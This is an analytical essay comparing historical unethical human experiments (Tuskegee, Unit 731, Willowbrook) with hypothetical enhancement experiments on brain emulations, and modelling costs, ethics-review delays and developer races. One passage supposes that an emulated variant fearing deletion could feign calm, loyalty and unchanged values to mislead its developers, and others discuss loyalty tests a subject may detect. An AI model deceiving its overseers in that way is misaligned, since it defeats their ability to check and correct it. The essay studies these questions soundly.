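The Tuskegee study's broad finding, that untreated syphilis damages the heart and shortens life, was surely right. Some of the men obtained treatment, which would tend to make the disease look milder, so the real damage was probably worse. But doctors already knew in 1932 that untreated syphilis was this harmful. An earlier Norwegian study had followed untreated patients, and a leading American textbook published in 1933 put the risk of relapse, progression or death at 25–30% without treatment and about 5% with it. The textbook's author still advised the Tuskegee team, on the theory that syphilis in Black patients was almost a different disease.

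The doctors also assumed that Black men would not seek treatment, so they saw the study as only observing nature. But the men took part because the doctors offered them treatment. The Public Health Service then tried to keep them from getting it elsewhere, and in 1941 gave the local draft board the names of 256 men to exclude from the army's treatment programme. In 1970 a Public Health Service official wrote that nothing the study found would prevent or cure a single infection.

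### Unit 731 and the price of its data

Unit 731 was a secret Japanese army unit in occupied Manchuria that experimented on prisoners between 1936 and 1945 to develop biological weapons. *A Scientific Method to the Madness of Unit 731's Human Experimentation* (Johnson, 2021) cites an estimate from a Soviet trial that the unit experimented on 500 to 600 people a year. The unit killed all of them, and the army burned almost all of the unit's records as the war ended.

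American investigators interviewed the scientists, and the United States gave them immunity instead of prosecuting them. A report quoted in the Protection of Conscience Project's *Complicity after the fact* says that American laboratories could not have obtained such information "because of scruples" about experiments on people, and expresses the hope that the men who supplied it will be spared embarrassment. Another American document, quoted by China Daily (2022), says that the data's importance to national security far outweighed the value of war crimes trials.

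These officials believed that researchers without limits know things that careful researchers cannot find out, which is the assumption this argument depends on. But their enthusiasm is weak evidence that the data were good. They also wanted to keep the information from the Soviet Union, and a government may give up a lot just to stop a rival from getting something.

Historians have mostly thought less of the data. Sheldon Harris, who wrote a history of the unit, agreed with an early American investigator that the experiments were crude and ineffective, and thought the results were of minor significance at best. Till Bärnighausen thought most of the work lacked rigour, but made exceptions for the experiments on freezing, mustard gas and tuberculosis. *Cultural context in medical ethics* reports that current scholars doubt the value of what the unit's commander, Shiro Ishii, told the Americans.

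Johnson disagrees with Harris. He argues that the unit formed hypotheses, tested them on prisoners and revised them, and that it later applied the results in attacks that started epidemics in China. His evidence comes mainly from testimony at the Soviet trial in Khabarovsk, where staff had reasons to tell the court what it wanted to hear. His standard for rigour is also so low that almost any persistent trial and error would meet it. He treats sample size as a minor matter, even though the experiments used five or six people at a time.

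However, trial and error may be enough for a developer. A team that wants a more able emulation doesn't have to explain why a change helps or convince a journal. In Johnson's account, the unit dropped methods that failed and kept those that worked, which shows that bad science can still produce something that works.

The unit's scientists also published some of their findings, describing their human subjects as monkeys. Readers who believed this would have drawn false conclusions about both monkeys and people.

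### Hepatitis at Willowbrook

The Willowbrook hepatitis studies are harder to dismiss because other scientists used the results and they held up. Willowbrook was a New York State institution for children with intellectual disabilities. It was built for 3,000 people but at one time housed more than 6,000, and hepatitis spread constantly. From 1956 a New York University team, led at first by Robert Ward and later by Saul Krugman, deliberately infected newly admitted children with the local virus in a separate, well-staffed unit. The team's main early paper, *Evidence for Two Distinctive Clinical Epidemiological and Immunological Types of Infection* (1967), covers about 250 infected children.

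*The Willowbrook Hepatitis Studies Revisited* (Krugman, 1986) reports that the Willowbrook team showed there were two kinds of hepatitis, now called A and B, and that B could spread by close contact as well as through needles and blood. The team also found that an injection of antibodies could prevent hepatitis B, and made a crude forerunner of a vaccine from heated serum. Doctors had suspected for years that there were two diseases, but The Spectator (1971) says nobody had been able to confirm it in the laboratory.

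Krugman defended the studies until the end of his life. He argued that most of the children would have caught hepatitis anyway, that it was mild at their age, that the special unit protected them from the institution's other infections, and that their parents had consented. In a 1971 letter to *The Lancet*, Stephen Goldby argued that a children's doctor in such a place had a duty to improve it, not to turn it to his own advantage. The parents' consent is also doubtful, because the hepatitis unit still had places when Willowbrook stopped ordinary admissions for lack of space.

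Krugman's defence is also a good reason to doubt that he needed to infect anyone. If nearly every new child was going to catch hepatitis, the team could have waited for natural infections and taken blood regularly. It was already collecting thousands of blood samples during routine surveys and examinations. In the 1970s, the team tested stored samples from children who had fallen ill naturally and found that both viruses had been present since 1956.

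Another route began with patients who had received many blood transfusions. In his Nobel lecture, *Australia Antigen and the Biology of Hepatitis B*, Blumberg describes searching their blood for antibodies against proteins from other people. He found the first after testing 13 patients. It had nothing to do with hepatitis, but he kept searching, and an antibody from a different patient later led him to a protein that turned out to belong to the hepatitis B virus. He did this without infecting anyone. Krugman says his own samples helped establish the link between this protein and the disease, which is probably true.

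Because Krugman infected his subjects deliberately, he knew the date and source of each infection, which gave him a clearer answer sooner. Hepatitis researchers would probably have reached the same findings without deliberate infection, but later. A developer in a race might think the time saved justifies unethical experiments.

The team also wrongly believed until 1967 that it was dealing only with hepatitis A, which leaves no lasting infection. Bunk's *The Horrors of Hepatitis Research* reviews *Dangerous Medicine*, Sydney Halpern's history of the wider American programme, which used more than 3,700 people over thirty years, including over 800 children. The review gives the chance of long-term infection with hepatitis B as about 30% for people under 19, compared with 2–6% for adults, and long-term infection can lead to liver cancer. Krugman could describe the infections as mild partly because,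 according to BioEdge, the researchers did no long-term follow-up.

### Beecher's list

Scandals are a poor guide to how often unethical research produces good science, since the worst cases attract the most attention. *Ethics and Clinical Research*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1966 by Henry Beecher, a professor of anaesthesia at Harvard, provides a better sample. It describes 22 studies that he considered unethical, most of them from respected institutions, without naming the researchers. Beecher also reviewed 100 consecutive studies on people that one excellent journal had accepted for publication, and thought that 12 were unethical.

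In one of Beecher's examples, doctors wanted to know how often typhoid fever returned after two kinds of treatment. They gave the antibiotic chloramphenicol to 251 charity patients and withheld it from 157 others, although earlier work had shown that it saved lives. Of the treated patients, 20 died (8%), compared with 36 of the others (23%). Beecher noted that about 23 of those 36 would probably have lived with the drug. The difference was too large to be chance, so the finding that chloramphenicol saves lives was valid, but it was useless because the doctors already knew it.

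In another example, doctors injected live cancer cells into 22 patients at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn. They wanted to know whether people weakened by other illnesses would reject the cells as healthy people did, and found that they would. The patients did not know the cells were cancerous. According to a research ethics timeline from Missouri Western State University, they thought they were having a skin test, and the researchers were later found guilty of fraud, deceit and unprofessional conduct. Healthy prisoners had earlier agreed to similar injections knowing what they were, so the doctors could probably have found willing patients by telling the truth.

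Beecher's list suggests that unethical research is often competent. *Were Tuskegee & Willowbrook 'studies in nature'?* similarly argues that something other than "mad science" was at work in those two studies. But the list can't give a success rate, because Beecher could only find published experiments, and failed studies often go unpublished.

### Which causes of failure would carry over

Several problems that spoiled these experiments would matter less with emulations. The Dachau experiments used prisoners as substitutes for healthy airmen, whereas a developer could test changes directly on the emulation it wants to improve. It could start every variant from a file saved when the emulation was rested and well. The results may not apply to an emulation of a different person, but the developer could test that too.

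Comparison groups would also be far better than at Tuskegee. The developer can run the unaltered copy in the same surroundings, and no subject can move between groups. Using identical copies reduces the number of subjects needed. If scores on a reasoning test vary between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, and a team wants to detect an improvement of 3, a comparison between different people needs about 390 in each group at the usual thresholds. If repeated runs of the same copy vary by only 3 points, 16 runs of the variant and 16 of the original are enough.

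Testing many variants creates another problem, because some will score well by luck. If a thousand variants are no better than the original and scores vary by 3 points from run to run, the best will probably look about 10 points better. A second test with new questions would expose most of these false winners. Even a careless developer would want to run it, because it takes little effort and helps them build a better product.

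Fraud would also be harder with emulations, because anyone who has the saved file and the records can rerun an experiment and compare the outcome, whereas nobody can repeat Rascher's experiments. But this check only works if whoever has the file wants to know the answer. A team leader whose budget depends on good results might delete unfavorable runs, as Cutler left unfavorable data out of his summaries.

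Secrecy is more likely to remain. Secret research can be excellent, as the atomic bomb project showed, if enough able people inside it are free to criticise. But researchers who hide their work because others would condemn it tend to let in only people who already approve. The doctors who ran the Guatemala experiments kept out an advisory group and a rival scientist who knew the subject well. *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* says the army set up its secret units because those involved understood the experiments were inhumane. An emulation developer hiding cruel experiments would have the same reason to keep out good critics.

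Publishing research openly does not guarantee that anyone will challenge it, either. Medical journals published the Tuskegee papers for decades, and Brandt found no significant protest from doctors. Many of the papers' readers shared the researchers' beliefs about Black patients.

Something similar could happen with emulations if developers and their critics all assumed that software cannot suffer. When the Tuskegee men complained that spinal taps had harmed them, one doctor treated it as a joke. A developer that dismisses a variant's complaints as meaningless output may miss an early sign that the alteration has damaged it. A false belief about the subjects can therefore lead to bad science as well as excuse cruelty, and exact copies do not correct that belief.

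Damage that develops slowly would also still be easy to miss. Krugman's team never learned what became of the children, and a developer that tests a variant for an hour won't learn whether it becomes depressed or unstable after a year. Even at five times human speed, a year of the variant's life takes more than two months to run. A careless developer that ignores how the variant feels could still run the long test, but one in a hurry is likely to skip it.

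Subjects can also distort the results themselves. Some of the Tuskegee men did so unknowingly by getting penicillin from other doctors. A variant would have a stronger motive to mislead and a better idea of what was going on, because it remembers everything the original knew, probably including that the developer deletes variants that fail. Resetting it erases its memory of earlier tests but not that knowledge. It can't fake solving a problem that is beyond it, but it can pretend to be calm, loyal and unchanged. The developer has a complete record of its brain states, but without a good theory of the brain may not be able to tell which ones mean it is lying.

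Careless experiments on emulations would therefore probably raise abilities that a short test can measure, and would do so more often than the record of Dachau or Guatemala suggests. I expect they would be much worse at showing whether the improved emulation has kept its original character and values. A variant with no reason to fear deletion is more likely to say that something feels wrong, so the careful developer gets better information on this question, which matters most to an emulation-first programme.

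### Whether it is right to use the results

Beecher thought that journals should refuse to publish unethically obtained data, even valuable data, partly to discourage others from obtaining data that way. Goldby wanted authors to stop citing the Willowbrook studies, or at least to add a warning. After Berger published his criticism of the Dachau experiments, the letter *Nazi science* (1991) in the same journal objected that the journal had printed the data while explaining why they were unfit for use.

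The case for using valid results from unethical experiments is that ignoring the results doesn't help the victims and might harm a future patient. This seems right when the people responsible are dead or in prison and nobody profits. The Unit 731 bargain was much worse than citing such results, because the scientists received their freedom in exchange for the data. Anyone later considering similar experiments could reasonably conclude that a government might protect them if the results were interesting enough.

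Buying an improved emulation from a careless developer would be more like the bargain than the citation, since the money would pay for more experiments. Hepatitis data can go unused without harming anyone, but a boycott of emulations might do harm, because the result of an enhancement experiment may be a person who did not choose how it was made and may need work or computing power to keep running. A country could refuse to pay the developer or to copy its methods and still offer that emulation somewhere to live.

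## How much ethical limits would slow an emulation programme

Careless experiments would probably make some emulations more capable, so it matters how much sooner a careless developer would get one than a careful developer. That depends on which ethical limits the careful developer keeps, because limits can slow an enhancement programme in three ways.

- A cap reduces the number of variants a team can run at once. A ceiling on total suffering could work like this, and so could a ban on deleting failed variants, if keeping them ties up equipment that new ones need.
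- A delay adds time to each cycle. Outside review is the main example.
- A prohibition rules out a whole class of experiment, such as any alteration likely to cause severe pain.

Asking for consent takes time, some variants will refuse or leave, and experiments that work only if the subject doesn't know about them become impossible.

### Testing fewer variants

In each cycle the team keeps the best variant, so a cap matters only if it changes how good that variant is likely to be. Suppose the variants' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the original's score. The expected gain is then how far the best variant in a batch scores above the original on average, measured in standard deviations (a unit for how widely scores spread).

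This average has no exact formula, but a computer can find it numerically (*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*). For batches of up to 100 million variants, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the expected best as (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, where n is the number of variants and ln is the natural logarithm.

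| Variants tested | Expected best, in standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

A team that tests 100 variants per cycle instead of 10,000 gains about a third less from each one. It would need about 15 cycles to match what a team testing 10,000 achieves in 10, so using 99% fewer subjects per cycle makes the work take only about 50% longer.

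Small successive batches also yield more improvement per subject. Testing 10,000 variants in one batch gains 3.9 standard deviations. Testing them in 100 successive batches of 100, each starting from the last winner, would in theory gain about 250, though improvements would surely get harder to find long before that. A cap therefore slows a programme most when each cycle takes a long time.

However, the normal distribution overstates the careful developer's prospects, because it assumes that half of all alterations help. Shulman expects most to leave the emulation cognitively impaired or mentally ill. Similarly, *How far can you go?* (Kell and Roberts, 2026), a review of research on protein variants, reports that mutations in an already selected protein are more often harmful than helpful. *Phenotypic effect of mutations in evolving populations of RNA molecules* finds the same in simulated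 RNA, though the balance depends strongly on how well optimised the starting molecules are. The same may be true of alterations to the human brain, which is already highly optimised.

Suppose the average variant scores two standard deviations below the original. The best of 100 variants would then beat the original by about 0.5 standard deviations, and the best of 10,000 by about 1.9. The same cap of 100 variants would now remove nearly three quarters of the gain.

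The shape of the upper tail matters too, because very large improvements are extremely rare under a normal distribution but less so under an exponential one. *The Distribution of Fitness Effects of Beneficial Mutations in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a study of a bacterium, found that the benefits of helpful mutations followed an exponential distribution, even when the starting bacteria were 20–30% less fit.

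If one alteration in a hundred helps, and the sizes of the improvements are exponentially distributed with a mean of one unit, a team testing 10,000 variants per cycle finds about 100 improvements, the best worth about 5.2 units on average. A team capped at 100 variants finds one improvement on average, finds none in 37% of its cycles, and gains about 0.8 units per cycle. The cap therefore cuts the gain per cycle by about 85%, and the careful team needs six or seven cycles to match one of its rival's.

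Not all the biological evidence points this way. The RNA study notes that data from a virus that infects bacteria are inconsistent with the exponential shape and suggest that the benefit of any one mutation has a maximum. If so, thousands of extra variants add little once a few have come close to that maximum. Kell and Roberts also report that changing how much of a protein a cell makes helps about as often as it harms. By analogy, turning an existing brain mechanism up or down might be safer than redesigning it, and a careful team could start there. But these findings concern molecules and microbes, and nobody knows whether minds behave similarly.

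A careful developer could also choose its variants better. Kell and Roberts simulated evolution on random strings of letters and found that each equal increase in the best score required a population many times larger. A population of 10¹⁵ strings would reach a best score of only about 1,533 out of a possible 2,376. They conclude that researchers need good predictive models, and estimate that 100,000 to a million measured examples could be enough to model a typical protein. A brain would presumably need far more, though some of the data could come from emulated animals or simulated patches of tissue. Careless developers could use prediction too, but it would make their advantage in the number of variants less important.

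### Computing limits everyone

The calculation so far assumes that the careless team tests 10,000 variants, but the team probably couldn't run that many at once. A human emulation has to keep 3 to 5 petabytes of data in working memory (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes), which takes 10,000 to 40,000 high-end chips. At about $2 per chip per hour, renting them costs $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The rest of this calculation uses middle figures of 20,000 chips and $40,000 an hour.

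Ten thousand variants would then need 200 million chips. Forecasts put the world's stock at about 40 million by the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027. A developer with 1% of the 2027 stock could run 50 variants at once, so an ethical cap of 100 variants would not affect it.

Variants can take turns using the same slots, however. If an emulation runs at five times human speed, the most that current estimates allow, a test that lasts an hour for the emulation takes 12 minutes and costs about $8,000. Fifty slots could run 6,000 such tests a day, and 10,000 tests would cost about $80 million. A test that lasts a year for the emulation would take 73 days and cost about $70 million, so 10,000 of them would cost $700 billion.

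The careless developer can therefore use large numbers of emulations only in short tests, which are the most likely to miss slow damage. Researchers may eventually find simplified models that need far less computing, and ethical caps would then slow the careful developer more.

### Keeping the failures

A team banned from deleting failed variants could still store them without running them. At cloud prices of about $20 per terabyte per month, storing one variant would cost $60,000 to $100,000 a month, compared with $29 million a month to run it continuously.

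Storage is a minor expense for a team that runs long tests. Storing fifty failures from year-long tests would cost about $4 million a month, compared with $3.5 billion for the tests. But for an hour-long test, a month's storage costs about ten times as much as the test. Ten thousand failures from hour-long tests would fill 30 to 50 exabytes (an exabyte is a thousand petabytes). Storing them, even on the developer's own disks, might cost $300 million to $2.5 billion, compared with $80 million for the tests.

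The team could probably save much of this by storing only the differences between each variant and the original, since an hour of life should change only a small part of the brain. Without such a method, a ban on deletion would in practice cap the number of short tests.

A rule that failed variants must keep running would be far harsher. If 990 of a thousand variants failed, running them all continuously would take about 20 million chips, half the world's expected stock at the end of 2026, and cost almost $350 billion a year. Running each for only one day a year would cost about $1 million per variant and, at five times human speed, give it five days of experience. A developer could afford that for a few dozen variants, though it is unclear whether five days a year is a decent life.

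### Adding time to each cycle

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how long a project would take with AI. It divides the time for work that AI can accelerate by the speed-up factor, then adds the time that nothing can shorten. In the paper's example, a 36-month project includes three months of biological waiting. Very capable AI cuts the project to 3.6 months, so the waiting rises from 8% of the total to 83%.

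Outside review could play the same part in an enhancement experiment. Adapting the formula gives:

cycle time = (design + judging) ÷ a + test length ÷ s + review ÷ k

Here *a* is how many times faster AI makes the design and judging, *s* is the emulation's speed compared with a human's, and *k* is the number of cycles each approval covers. Test length is the time the variant experiences during the test.

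Suppose the team spends two days designing and two days judging, with no help from AI, and the emulation runs at five times human speed. Suppose also that review takes 29 days, the typical wait for British drug trials according to the Health Research Authority's *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025* (2026). The authority oversees research ethics committees in England.

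| Test length, in the variant's time | No review | New review every cycle | One review per ten cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 days | 33 days | 7 days |
| 30 days | 10 days | 39 days | 13 days |
| 1 year | 77 days | 106 days | 80 days |

Requiring a new review every cycle makes a cycle with an hour-long test eight times as long, but adds less than 40% to one with a year-long test. The proportional delay grows as the rest of the work gets faster. If AI made design and judging ten times faster and emulations ran at 100 times human speed, a cycle with a 30-day test would take less than a day without review and about 30 days with it, so a careful developer would spend nearly all its time waiting for permission.

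### How long ethics review takes

The 29 days is the 2025 median for review by both an ethics committee and the medicines regulator. Reviews elsewhere tend to be slower. Crosby, Malavisi and colleagues (2023), in *Factors influencing the time to ethics and governance approvals for clinical trials*, studied 150 trial start-ups (each the preparation of one site to join one trial), most of them in Australia, at 91 sites. Ethics approval took a median of 48 days, with a range of 0 to 369. The sample may not be typical, because the company that supplied the data had complete records readily available for fewer than one start-up in twenty.

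*An international study to explore the feasibility of collecting standardised outcome data* reports a mean wait of 16.5 weeks for ethics approval across seven research centres, from 11 weeks in Japan to 34 in Brazil, where the pandemic and a second, national approval caused delays. If each 10-day test needed a new review, a 48-day wait would make the cycle almost six times as long as it would be without review, and a 16.5-week wait would make it more than 12 times as long.

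Medical researchers can tolerate these waits because their projects are already slow. The eight senior biomedical researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed had led projects averaging 72 months, and rated ethics approval among the least time-consuming parts. In Crosby and colleagues' data, ethics approval and hospital approval together took about a third of the time needed to open a site. The UK government's *Government drives forward its 150-day clinical trial target* (2026) puts the average set-up time for commercial trials at 122 days, down from 169 the year before. The same review would take up a much larger share of a ten-day cycle.

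### Standing approvals and faster reviewers

A review board could approve a class of experiments instead of each batch. For example, it might allow changes up to a set size in the connection strengths of one brain region, in tests lasting up to a month, and require the team to stop if a variant's distress passes some threshold. The developer could then run repeated cycles and report the results.

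Medical regulators already do something similar. According to Oxford Population Health, which ran the British COVID-19 treatment trial RECOVERY, the team added new drugs after patients had begun to enrol. In February 2026 the FDA proposed guidance on gene-editing treatments for very rare diseases. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a company could test several versions of a treatment, each aimed at a different mutation in the same gene, under a single application. That is close to approving a class of alterations, although FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) is still a draft and is not binding.

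Treating each new batch as an amendment to an approved study would help less. British ethics committees take a median of 19 days to review a substantial amendment, compared with 29 for a new drug trial. In Crosby and colleagues' data, sites that accepted another committee's approval took a median of 34 days instead of 67, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other features of the trials.

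Standing approvals have a weakness specific to enhancement, because each cycle starts from the last winner. By the tenth cycle, the approval covers an emulation the board has never examined, and a change that was safe for the original may not be safe for its descendant. The board should probably let an approval lapse after a fixed number of cycles, or earlier if tests show that the emulation's character has shifted.

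Boards can also decide faster. The FDA took one week to approve a personalised gene-editing treatment for KJ, a baby waiting for a liver transplant, according to OTS's *FDA's Plausible Mechanism Pathway for Personalized Therapies* (2026). But expedited review does not guarantee speed. *Operational Research to Support Rapid Evidence-Based Responses to Outbreaks* examined 16 studies during the COVID-19 pandemic, for which ethics review took a median of 50 days. Twelve of the teams used expedited review but did not get faster answers. They blamed slow procedures, infrequent meetings and committees unfamiliar with this kind of research.

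More fundamental changes have worked better. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Time to approve UK clinical trials has more than halved, says MHRA* reports that the British medicines regulator cut approval times from 91 days in 2018 to 41 in June 2025 by using AI and matching the depth of each review to the trial's risk.

Much of the time ethics approval takes is probably spent waiting for reviewers to start. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a study in which journal peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each round. Members of British ethics committees are volunteers, so a paid, full-time board might well decide in a few days. Four of the seven researchers who answered the question thought it plausible that AI could eventually make ethics approval about 100 times faster. A person could still make the decision, with AI preparing the documents.

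Emulations could also serve as reviewers once the first ones exist. An emulation running at five times human speed could do six hours' work in 72 minutes, using about $48,000 of computing. That is small compared with the more than $5 million it costs to test a single variant for 30 days. If the board decided within a day, the example cycle would take 11 days instead of 10.

However, a reviewer that runs on the developer's own computers is hardly independent, because the developer can switch it off. A board of copies of one person would share that person's blind spots, so it should count as one opinion. The reviewers would also need protection themselves.

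### Why a prohibition has no delay figure

Some prohibitions have almost no effect on progress. If a rule excluded a random half of all possible alterations, the team would test 5,000 variants instead of 10,000. It would lose about 5% of its gain, assuming the variants' effects are normally distributed. A prohibition seriously hinders a team only when it rules out improvements that the team can't find elsewhere.

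Suppose a careful developer refuses to alter what an emulation finds boring, because that could turn an unwilling worker into a willing one. A careless rival makes its own emulation less prone to boredom and gets a worker that can concentrate on tedious tasks for 16 hours at a time. The careful developer might match this at once by starting a rested copy every hour and storing the tired one. Or it might take five years to find another alteration with the same effect, or no such alteration might exist.

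Ethical limits could therefore cause no delay, a five-year delay or a permanent one. Even a small chance of a permanent delay makes the average infinite, so a single figure would be useless. It makes more sense to estimate the chance that an acceptable route exists and how much the developer loses without one. Sometimes a prohibition leads researchers to look for such a route, as when scientists who objected to destroying embryos looked for another source of stem cells.

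Other prohibitions would limit what developers can learn rather than slow their work. Shulman suggests checking emulations' loyalties with exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of their software. A developer that refuses to deceive its subjects can't use staged situations, and may never learn how an emulation behaves when it believes the stakes are real. Psychologists sometimes ask volunteers to agree in advance that a study may mislead them. An emulation could agree to this too, but it would then treat every unusual event as a possible test.

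### When limits save time

Ethical limits can also speed up a programme. A variant that wants the experiment to succeed will try equally hard every time, whereas a resentful or frightened one may not, so its scores may vary more. If the spread of scores doubles, the team needs four times as many runs to detect the same improvement.

Willing subjects helped the RECOVERY trial move quickly. The BMJ reports that it enrolled more than 11,000 patients at 176 hospitals and announced its first successful treatment 98 days after the lead researchers drafted the protocol. One hospital consultant thought 95% of patients were delighted that a trial was taking place there. But the pandemic also brought many patients, public money and staff who put off retirement to help, so willingness can explain only part of the speed.

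Honest reports could save more time than cooperation, because the team would learn of a fault before building on it. Suppose that one in ten of a careless team's winning variants has hidden damage, which the team discovers only after four more cycles. It then has to throw away all five cycles of work. On average, each lasting improvement takes about 1.6 cycles, or 16 days with ten-day cycles.

If honest reports cut the rate of hidden damage to one in 50, the careful team needs about 1.1 cycles per lasting improvement. With one review per ten cycles, each improvement takes 14 days, slightly less than the careless team's 16. With a new review every cycle, it takes 43 days.

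A serious accident could delay the careless team much more. If a court or worried investors halted its work for six months, it would lose 18 ten-day cycles. But the accident might also stop careful developers, as He Jiankui's experiment stopped other researchers who hoped to use embryo editing in patients.

### Which numbers are guesses

In the mildest case above, both developers can test only 50 variants at a time, each test takes 30 days, and the careful developer has a standing approval. It takes about 1.3 times as long as its rival, or is slightly faster if honest reports save as much as the example assumes.

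In the worst case, each test takes an hour, one alteration in a hundred helps, the careful team is limited to 100 variants against its rival's 10,000, and every cycle needs a new review. The careless team takes about six days per cycle, including almost two days to run its 10,000 tests, while the careful team takes 33 days. Because it also gains less per cycle, the careful team progresses nearly 40 times more slowly.

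These inputs are not equally reliable. The review times were measured, but in medical research. The expected best score in a batch is calculated, and is correct if the scores follow the assumed distribution. The computing and storage figures are engineering estimates for a machine nobody has built, and could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

The rest are guesses, including the share of alterations that help, the size of the improvements, the days spent on design and judging, how long a test must run and the rate of hidden damage. The first is especially important because it largely determines whether a hundredfold cap removes a third of the gain or 85% of it.

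Emulating animals could let researchers replace some of these guesses with measurements. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) reports that no one has yet recorded a whole brain at the level of single cells in any organism. It estimates that emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and could happen within the decade.

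## Whether the lead passes to the least careful

A careful developer can finish before a faster rival if it starts early enough. *To regulate or not* (2019) models competition between AI developers as a race to complete a fixed number of steps, W. A team that follows safety procedures completes one step per round, while a team that ignores them completes s steps, where s is more than one. On these assumptions, the careful team wins if it has completed more than W × (1 − 1/s) steps when the careless team starts.

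Suppose an emulation programme takes 50 cycles. In the case where ethical limits slow work least, the careful developer's cycle takes 13 days and its rival's takes 10, so the careful developer needs a head start of about five months. In the worst case, the rival finishes a cycle every six days and the careful developer is nearly 40 times slower. The rival then needs about 300 days to finish, and the careful developer needs a head start of about 30 years.

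The model also assumes that only the careless team bears the risk of disaster. If that team has a one in five chance of ruining its own project, the careful team wins at least one race in five, however slow it is.

### When each team reacts to the others

Real developers do not pick a speed and keep to it, because they watch each other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how far competing teams would cut their precautions in response to one another. They had AI in mind, but wrote that the model could apply to other technology races. It has four variables:

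- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ.
- s is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest c − s finishes first, where c is its skill and s, between 0 and 1, is its level of precaution. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score, so when μ, the maximum possible skill, is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

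Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its precautions by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it also raises the risk of disaster in the one case in n in which it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that exceeds 1.

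Adding teams makes the race more dangerous. Each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own recklessness, but the benefit of cutting corners stays the same. Greater enmity between teams also increases the danger, because beating the others is worth more to each team.

If each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', it sets its precautions at s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take fewer precautions to make up for their lower capability. If everyone's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. To overtake a leader with precautions s, the second team has to cut its own to more than Δ below that level. This is worthwhile only if its chance of success, about s − Δ, exceeds s(1 − e), the value it expects from letting the leader win. The leader is therefore safe from a challenge as long as its s is no higher than Δ/e.

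With μ = 2, these formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because a team takes fewer precautions when it knows it is weak, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. But adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because a weak team is then less likely to win. With μ = 4 and enmity 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

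In the public version, suppose that dropping every precaution would save two years and the leader is one year ahead, so Δ is 0.5. With enmity at 1, the leader takes only half the precautions, and its project has an even chance of disaster. With enmity at 0.5, the leader can take every precaution.

In all three versions, the most capable team wins. When teams know only their own capability, the most capable team is also the most careful, because it has the least need to take risks. The model therefore supports the worry that competition will lower everyone's standards, but not the claim that the least careful team wins.

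### Why ethical limits are harder to keep than safety precautions

That result assumes that a developer puts itself at risk by cutting corners. But ignoring consent or deleting failed variants mostly harms the variants. In the model, a developer that doesn't care about them has no reason to keep any limit and will drop them all.

Suppose a team like that races one that keeps all its limits whatever happens. The careful team wins only if its capability exceeds the other team's by more than 1. If both capabilities are random, that happens in one race in eight when μ is 2, and in about two races in five when μ is 10. Without the limits, each team would win half the time. So ethical limits greatly reduce the careful team's chances when capability varies little, but only slightly when it varies widely.

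Some ethical limits also protect the developer, for example when a variant reports a fault early because it has no reason to fear deletion. The original model applies reasonably well to those limits.

Two rivals can also agree to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop a technology, from a complete pause to full speed. Disaster becomes possible when their capabilities get ahead of safety progress. Evenly matched firms both pause if they are slightly past the safe point, but race if they are far past it. Patience, faster safety research and greater danger make a pause easier to sustain. But this gives firms no reason to pause over suffering among variants, because the danger has to threaten both firms and that suffering does not.

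Secrecy can do harm in this kind of race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Fudenberg and Koh found pauses harder to sustain when firms hide their capabilities. This seems to contradict Armstrong and his co-authors, but in their model each team chooses once and cannot respond to cheating. Knowing that a rival is close behind is dangerous if a team can only hurry, but useful if the two teams can make a deal and check that both keep it.

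### Stem cells after 2001

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any kind of tissue, but obtaining them usually destroys an embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells for the first time, but only on cell lines that already existed. American scientists could still use private or state money for research on new lines.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the policy's effect on American research. They counted papers that cited 16 founding articles in the field and compared American with foreign authors. They made the same comparison for RNA interference, another field that took off in 1998 and that the policy did not affect. American output was 35–40% below the expected level. The gap was nearly 59% in 2002–2003 and 29% in 2004–2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically detectable.

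Researchers at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely, while those elsewhere recovered only partly. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004, had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept the work physically separate from anything federally funded. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001. Little state money had arrived when the recovery began.

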